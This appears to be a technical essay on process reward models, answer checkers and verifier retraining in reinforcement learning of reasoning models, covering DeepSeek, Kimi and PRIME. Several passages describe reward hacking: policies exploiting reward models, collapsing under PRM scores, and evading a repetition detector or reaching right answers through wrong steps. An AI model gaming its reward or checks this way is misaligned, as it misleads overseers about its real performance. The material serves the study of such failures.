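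DeepSeek's experience shows how hard it is to build a reward model without loopholes. DeepSeek built its 66,000 training pairs by having DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of replies four times, with the order shuffled, and keeping only pairs with a clear winner. It also balanced the lengths of the winning and losing replies so that the reward model wouldn't prefer replies just for being long. Despite these sensible precautions, the policy still learned to exploit the reward model.

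The graph is also limited because it compares a helpfulness score with performance on programming problems, which the score was never meant to measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead compared two scores for the same responses. DeepSeek attributes the decline in programming performance to biases or errors in the reward model, but some of it could come from training the policy on one skill at the expense of another.

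### Answer checkers have loopholes too

DeepSeek checked final answers instead, but policies can exploit that as well. The Kimi team removed multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions, and problems guessable within eight tries, to guard against reward hacking, according to *Kimi k1.5*.

Comparing an answer with the key is also hard because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as $a^2-4$ and $(a+2)(a-2)$. The Kimi team trained two graders for this, on about 800,000 examples each. In manual spot checks, the grader that output only a score was right 84.4% of the time, and the one that reasoned first was right 98.5%. The team used the second grader.

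A grader's error rate matters most on hard problems. Suppose a policy gets 10% of its answers right, and the grader is as likely to accept a given wrong answer as to reject a given right one. If the grader errs about 15% of the time, 62% of the rewarded answers would be wrong. If it errs about 1.5% of the time, 12% would be wrong.

Even an accurate check can reinforce bad habits. Cheng and colleagues traced the failure of the run that collapsed at update 365 to long, highly repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer. No such solutions appeared until update 360, when the checker gave full marks to a few. The researchers tried giving these solutions zero, using a fixed rule with no neural network to detect repetition, but the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the rule missed. The Kimi team also guarded against repetition by cutting off solutions that repeated themselves and allowing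 for an extra penalty.

### A difference of kind or of degree

The two verifiers differ partly in whether their reward has a ceiling, but this depends on how developers use the scores. An answer checker scores each solution once, so its reward has a ceiling, and a policy that writes "Happy Birthday" gets no reward. Summing a PRM's step scores gives a reward with no ceiling, but developers can impose one by clipping the scores, differencing them or taking their minimum.

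A PRM and an answer checker also differ in how many bad solutions earn a high reward and how easily the policy finds them. To fool an answer checker, a policy usually has to produce the right answer, and when a hard problem has a long numerical answer, solving it may be the easiest way to do that. A PRM scores any text, including text unlike its training data, and the policy can reach a high score through a series of small changes. The difference is one of degree, but it is large. The PRM-only runs with the minimum failed at update 270, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with rule-based rewards, trained for more than 10,000 updates. These runs differed in many other ways, including model size, so the ratio of their update counts is a poor measure of the exact size of the gap.

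An answer checker can't detect hacking in which a policy reaches right answers through wrong steps. About half of the right-answer solutions to the hardest ProcessBench problems contained a wrong step, and a policy that learned to write more such solutions would appear successful on every test that counts final answers. Comparing accuracy alone therefore favours the answer checker, which rewards exactly what the test measures.

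The experiments support "inevitably" for a policy that collects summed PRM scores, with or without checked answers, and for PURE without checked answers, but not for PRMs in general. The clipped and differenced scores held up through five epochs, and the conditional reward model did so without checked answers. But none of these policies had more than 7 billion parameters. Gao, Xu and colleagues trained their larger models for about 1,300 GPU-hours each, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 101,000. A run that large could easily expose a loophole that didn't appear in the smaller ones.

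Cheng and colleagues themselves don't expect a better formula to be enough. They call it essential to keep retraining the PRM as the policy changes, but DeepSeek wanted to avoid spending resources on that retraining.

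## The cost of keeping the verifier current

DeepSeek published no estimate of what retraining a PRM would cost, but the settings it reported for DeepSeek-R1-Zero allow a rough one.

### Why a fixed verifier goes stale

A PRM is trained on data collected before the run begins, but the run changes how the policy writes. *DeepSeek-R1* tracks this change by counting ten reflective words, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", whose count rose five- to sevenfold over the run. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after update 8,000. A PRM trained on solutions from the first few thousand updates would therefore have had almost no examples of a paragraph that opens with "wait" and overturns the one before it.

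Labels from sampled completions can go out of date too. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* points out that they depend on the policy that writes the completions. In the egg problem, an early policy might recover from "44 eggs left" in one completion out of eight, and a later policy in seven out of eight. The soft label for the same text would rise from 0.125 to 0.875.

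The policy's writing also drifts towards whatever the PRM overrates, so the new text tends to be the text that the PRM judges worst.

### One round of retraining

To bring a PRM up to date, a developer has to:

1. sample solutions from the current policy
2. label their steps, using people, a model judge or sampled completions
3. retrain the PRM on the new labels
4. load the new PRM into the system that scores solutions, and check that it works better than the old one
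5. resume training the policy.

Labels are the most obvious expense, but the PRM also takes up memory. DeepSeek objected to PPO's value network partly because it is usually about as large as the policy, and a PRM of that size would have the same drawback. The PRM must also process every solution it scores, even in rounds when nobody retrains it.

DeepSeek's training system could already run a reward model. One module generated responses, a second loaded the reward model and a reference copy of the policy to process them, a third ran the rule-based checks, and a fourth updated the policy. Modules that used a model moved it out of GPU memory afterward to make room for the next. A fixed PRM would have been one more model to load at the scoring stage. A PRM that changes during the run also needs new step labels, and DeepSeek describes no module that produces them.

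Answer checking complicates the pipeline too. DeepSeek found that its rule-based checks tended to be slow, so it ran them alongside the other modules to hide the delay. But a rule-based check gives the same solution the same reward throughout the run, while a new PRM may score it differently. After a developer replaces the PRM, a rise in the average reward might mean the policy has improved or only that the new PRM is more lenient.

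### What relabelling would have cost for DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 GPUs for about 198 hours. The run had 10,400 updates of 512 responses each, so an update took about 69 seconds on average. DeepSeek didn't divide the responses into steps, so this illustration assumes 40 steps per response. It also assumes eight completions per step, the number that the Qwen team used. Relabelling one batch then takes

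$$512 \times 40 \times 8 = 163{,}840$$

partial completions.

If all steps are equally long, these completions average just under half the length of a full response, because a completion from step 1 has 39 steps left to write and one from step 40 has none. Relabelling a batch would still mean generating 156 times as much text as the batch contains.

The time estimates assume that generating responses took half of the run, or 99 hours, and that completions are generated at the same speed. The last column uses DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

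| Batches to relabel | Partial completions | Extra time on 512 GPUs | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every batch | 1.7 billion | 21 months | $15.8 million |
| One batch in 16 | 106 million | 40 days | $1 million |
| One batch in 400 | 4.3 million | 39 hours | $40,000 |

DeepSeek estimated that the whole run cost $202,000, so relabelling every batch would have been far too expensive. Labelling a sample costs much less. DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 batches, so labelling one batch in 16 would sample every round of generation. Labelling one batch in 400 would match how often DeepSeek replaced its reference model with the latest policy.

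With 300 steps per response instead of 40, each of the extra costs would be nearly eight times as high. Binary search would cut the 40 checks per response to at most six, though it can mislabel solutions that recover from mistakes.

Labeling with a model judge would take far less compute than labeling with sampled completions. If the judge wrote as much text as the policy, judging one batch in 16 would add about 6% to the text generated. DeepSeek's complaint about the resources needed for retraining therefore applies mainly to sampled labels that a developer refreshes often. With a judge, the harder problem is labeling difficult mathematics accurately.

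Refreshing the PRM once every 400 updates might also be too slow, since Cheng and colleagues' PRM-only training had failed by update 270.

### PRIME updates the verifier from answers alone

In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) propose PRIME, a method that updates the verifier after every batch without labelling any steps. The team, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University and other institutions, cites DeepSeek's conclusions about PRMs as similar to its own. They estimate that labels based on sampling need about ten times as many rollouts (sampled responses) "for each step" as ordinary training. If this means ten completions per step, it is close to the eight assumed above, and a long response would need far more than ten times as many rollouts in total.

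PRIME's verifier is itself a language model, $\pi_\phi$. It starts as a copy of a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the two drift apart during training. The score for a whole response $y$ is the scaled logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models give it:

$$r_\phi(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $\beta$ is a scaling constant, which Cui and colleagues set to 0.05. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Each term serves as that token's reward:

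$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Here is how this might look in the egg problem, with invented probabilities:

| Number after "60 − 14 =" | Probability, reference model | Probability, verifier | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 0.65 | 0.93 | +0.018 |
| 44 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.090 |

The verifier learns only from whether final answers are right. Its loss is the usual cross-entropy, with the logistic function $\sigma$ turning the score of a whole response into a probability:

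$$-\left[\,r_o \log \sigma(r_\phi(y)) + (1-r_o)\log(1-\sigma(r_\phi(y)))\,\right]$$

where $r_o$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An update on a right answer raises the verifier's probability for the tokens in that response, and an update on a wrong answer lowers it. Over many responses, "44" turns up mostly in failures, so its probability falls, while "5 × 12 = 60" turns up in both and changes less.

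A round of training goes as follows:

1. The policy writes four responses to each of 256 questions.
2. A program checks the answers, and the system drops questions that are too easy or too hard for the policy.
3. The verifier and the reference model process each remaining response, which gives the token rewards.
4. The verifier learns from the same responses and their answer checks.
5. The algorithm works out an advantage from the token rewards and another from the answer check, and adds them together.
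6. The policy learns from the combined advantage.

Labels for the verifier take no extra work, because the training run already requires generating responses and checking their answers. Scoring each token also avoids having to decide where a step begins.

### What the implicit reward measures

Cui and colleagues describe the running total of the token rewards as an estimate of how well the response will turn out if the reference model continues it. The estimate weights the best continuations more heavily, so it is higher than an ordinary average. Each token's reward is the change in this estimate, so it measures progress.

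PRIME avoids the cost of labelling individual steps partly by not checking whether those steps are valid. If a response reaches the right answer through an invalid step, PRIME still trains the verifier on it as a success.

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced this kind of verifier, reports that adding *Math-Shepherd* step labels to the verifier's training brought no improvement. Step labels may be unnecessary, or these labels may have added little new information because labels from sampled completions also measure the chance of a right answer. The result doesn't show that human labels would be redundant.

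Cui and colleagues also present the token rewards as potential-based. But in PRIME, the potential of a finished solution is the verifier's score, which varies between solutions, so the policy can still gain by writing solutions that the verifier overrates. Any protection against this has to come from the answer check and updating the verifier.

### Updated and frozen verifiers

To test whether updating the verifier matters, Cui and colleagues trained one called EurusPRM on 500,000 additional responses from Llama and Qwen models. They kept it frozen in one training run and updated it after every batch in another. A third run started with an untrained verifier, a copy of the policy's starting model, and updated it too.

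"Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards" reports that a frozen verifier was highly accurate at first in telling right responses from wrong ones but gradually got worse as the policy changed, while both updated verifiers improved. The policy also scored higher on the benchmarks when EurusPRM was updated than when it was frozen.

This is direct evidence that verifiers go stale, but it concerns scores for whole responses. A verifier could get worse at predicting final answers and still find wrong steps as well as before, or the reverse.

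The untrained verifier performed best of the three, even though it initially gave every token a reward of zero. Cui and colleagues suggest this is because it learned only from the current policy's responses, while EurusPRM had learned from other models' responses. If they are right, a developer can skip the expensive step of building a PRM in advance.

The order in which the policy and the verifier were updated mattered less. Normally the policy learns from scores the verifier gave before its latest update. Rescoring the responses after that update made the scores more accurate but left the training rewards about the same, so a verifier that is one batch out of date seems good enough.

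### PRIME's overhead and gains

Cui and colleagues timed each stage of training for a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Stage | Answers only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| Generating responses | 282.4 s | 281.7 s |
| Updating the policy | 157.9 s | 156.6 s |
| Updating the verifier | – | 150.9 s |
| Everything else | 90.4 s | 91.1 s |
| Total | 530.7 s | 680.3 s |

The reported overhead is 24%, but these totals give 28%. Generation took 53% of the time in the answers-only run, close to the half assumed earlier for R1-Zero. The verifier needed no extra GPU memory because the training software moved the other models to CPU memory during verifier updates.

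Generation takes a larger share of training time when responses are long, and the overhead fell to about 18% in an experiment with a reasoning model. An overhead of 18% to 28% would have added 36 to 55 hours to R1-Zero's training and cost $36,000 to $57,000. Relabelling one batch in 400 would have cost about as much, but PRIME updates the verifier on every batch. These estimates are only a rough guide because R1-Zero has nearly 100 times as many parameters as the model that Cui and colleagues timed.

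If each update takes 28% longer, training still finishes sooner if it needs at least 22% fewer updates. Cui and colleagues found that PRIME needed 60% fewer updates to reach the same training reward, which made it about twice as fast overall.

They also tested PRIME with four training algorithms. RLOO, their default, resembles GRPO but compares each response with the average of the others in its group. REINFORCE uses no comparison at all. The figures are averages over seven mathematics and programming benchmarks after 240 steps:

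| Algorithm | Answers only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 38.1% | 41.0% |
| PPO | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| REINFORCE | 36.0% | 37.8% |
| GRPO | 36.1% | 37.8% |

(Cui and colleagues give 36.9% for RLOO with answers only, but the seven scores they list average 38.1%.)

PRIME helped in every case, but only slightly with GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used. More than half of the GRPO gain came from solving two more of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, and scores on two of the other benchmarks fell.

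PPO did no better than REINFORCE when both used answers only, even though PPO also trains a value network. A developer who drops that network can use the memory and computing time for a verifier instead. The verifier may not need to be large. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the average score was 32.0% with a 3-billion-parameter verifier, 32.6% with a 7-billion-parameter one and 31.8% with a 14-billion-parameter one.

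The evidence for long chains of thought is more limited. Cui and colleagues used PRIME to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs, and its average over five benchmarks rose from 48.9% to 52.0%. They compared this run with DeepScaleR, a project that trained the same model on checked answers. PRIME matched DeepScaleR's training accuracy in about a third as many steps, though Cui and colleagues had to estimate DeepScaleR's training curve from a published graph. On AIME 2024, the PRIME model scored 32.1%, compared with 33.9% for DeepScaleR at the end of the same stage of training.

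Longer runs might bring other problems. PRIME kept its lead over rewarding answers alone for 800 rounds of generation, or 3,200 policy updates, well past the point where the PRM-only runs by Cheng and colleagues failed. But when Cui and colleagues trained base models directly, as DeepSeek had with R1-Zero, improvement levelled off after about 50 steps, and they suspect this was because the responses had become less varied. Their largest model had 32 billion parameters.

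PRIME has become easier to adopt. In March 2025, the developers of veRL, the training library used in these experiments, added it to the library's main version, according to the project's code page, *PRIME* (2025).

But PRIME can help only on tasks whose answers can be checked. Cui and colleagues scored programs by the share of tests they passed, although *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) describes PRIME as applicable only to tasks with right-or-wrong outcomes. That paper's method learns from pairs of attempts at the same task, so it requires only a judgment of which attempt went better.

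### Doing without a separate verifier

Developers who don't use a step verifier avoid having to retrain one. *VinePPO* (2024), for example, replaces PPO's value network with estimates made by sampling several completions from the current policy at intermediate points in a solution. Because the samples come from the current policy, the estimates don't become outdated as the policy changes.

VinePPO requires about as much computation as relabelling every batch. Cui and colleagues compared it with their own method, PRIME, on a 1.1-billion-parameter model. After 96 steps, VinePPO had taken 13.94 hours and reached 18.4% on MATH-500, while PRIME had taken 1.22 hours and reached 18.8%. Although the developers of PRIME were testing a rival method, and the difference in accuracy is only about two problems, the elevenfold difference in time is what one would expect from sampling so many extra completions.

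Later methods are designed to choose better sampling points. *Attention as a Compass* (2025) argues that previous methods focused mainly on models that don't write long chains of thought, and that those methods were inefficient in where they branched and how they sampled. It proposes a more efficient method for reasoning models.

Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *PRL*, avoid both a verifier and the extra completions. Their method, Process Reward Learning, starts from a common training objective, which maximises the outcome reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

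$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(y) - \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})} \right]$$

The penalty is a sum over tokens, so it can be divided among the steps. Yao and colleagues derive process rewards from this objective and report that these rewards raised average accuracy and the share of problems solved at least once in several tries.

The objective with step rewards is reportedly essentially equivalent to the original, so the step rewards shouldn't change which policy is best, though they may help the policy learn faster. They are computed only from the final answer and the two models' probabilities, so they provide no independent evidence that a step is valid.

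*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* describes a method between these and PRIME. The method learns to predict whether a partial solution will reach the right answer and rewards each token according to how much it changes the prediction. It also uses these predictions to update the probabilities of likely tokens the policy didn't choose, so each response provides more feedback.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* describes another way to reduce the amount of PRM scoring. VeriGate, a 2026 method, uses PRM scores only when the outcome rewards within a group of responses give no learning signal, as when every response is wrong. This also reduces the policy's exposure to PRM errors. But when every response is wrong, the problem is usually hard, and verifiers tend to be least reliable on hard problems.

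### DeepSeekMath-V2 and Kimi K2

By late 2025, DeepSeek was itself retraining a learned verifier during training. It had left proofs out of R1's training data because their correctness is hard to determine. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025) describes a model that both writes and checks proofs. Its training alternates between improving the verifier and using it to improve the proof writer.

The verifier could report errors that didn't exist, so DeepSeek added a check on its reports, which it calls meta-verification. As the proofs became harder to judge, DeepSeek used more computation to check them and turned the results into new labels, so improving the verifier didn't require more human annotation. It also rewarded the model that writes the proofs for finding and fixing problems in its work before submitting it.

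Moonshot AI also kept a learned critic current while training Kimi K2, which it released in July 2025. The critic compared the model's responses against written criteria on tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing. Moonshot kept updating it during training, using the model's responses to problems that did have checkable answers.

Both developers thus accepted the resources needed to update a learned judge during a large run, at least for tasks that a rule-based verifier can't handle. This weakens DeepSeek's earlier objection to retraining. Retraining adds little for problems with numerical answers, which a simple check can already verify, but for proofs there may be no source of reward that takes fewer resources.

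Neither system settles the dispute over PRMs, because both judge whole responses. DeepSeek's proof verifier has to find faulty reasoning, so it addresses doubts that a model can judge validity. But the policy doesn't receive a reward for each step, so DeepSeek didn't have to define a step, label thousands of them after each update, or stop the policy from padding its proofs to collect more step rewards.

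### Whether the policy can replace the verifier

Feng and colleagues found that training a model on final answers also improves its ability to find errors. The policy itself could therefore serve as a verifier that never needs separate retraining.

Models can also pick up this ability by imitating a reasoning model. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen models on R1's outputs without further reinforcement learning, and Feng and colleagues compared them on ProcessBench with ordinary Qwen models and with Qwen's PRMs:

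| Model | ProcessBench, average F1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 19.9 |
| Qwen 7B, fine-tuned on R1's outputs | 53.0 |
| Qwen's improved PRM, 7B | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 49.3 |
| Qwen 32B, fine-tuned on R1's outputs | 76.7 |
| Qwen's improved PRM, 72B | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.5 |

At 7 billion parameters, the dedicated PRM still scored about 20 points higher than the fine-tuned reasoning model and took less compute to run. At 32 billion parameters, the reasoning model nearly matched a PRM more than twice its size. A developer training a small policy could still gain from a separate PRM, but DeepSeek would have spent resources maintaining a verifier that was worse at finding errors than the model it was training.

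A policy that judges its own steps stays current, but it may miss the mistakes it typically makes, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in the tests by Pandit and colleagues. More frequent updates wouldn't fix that unless some of the labels came from outside the policy.
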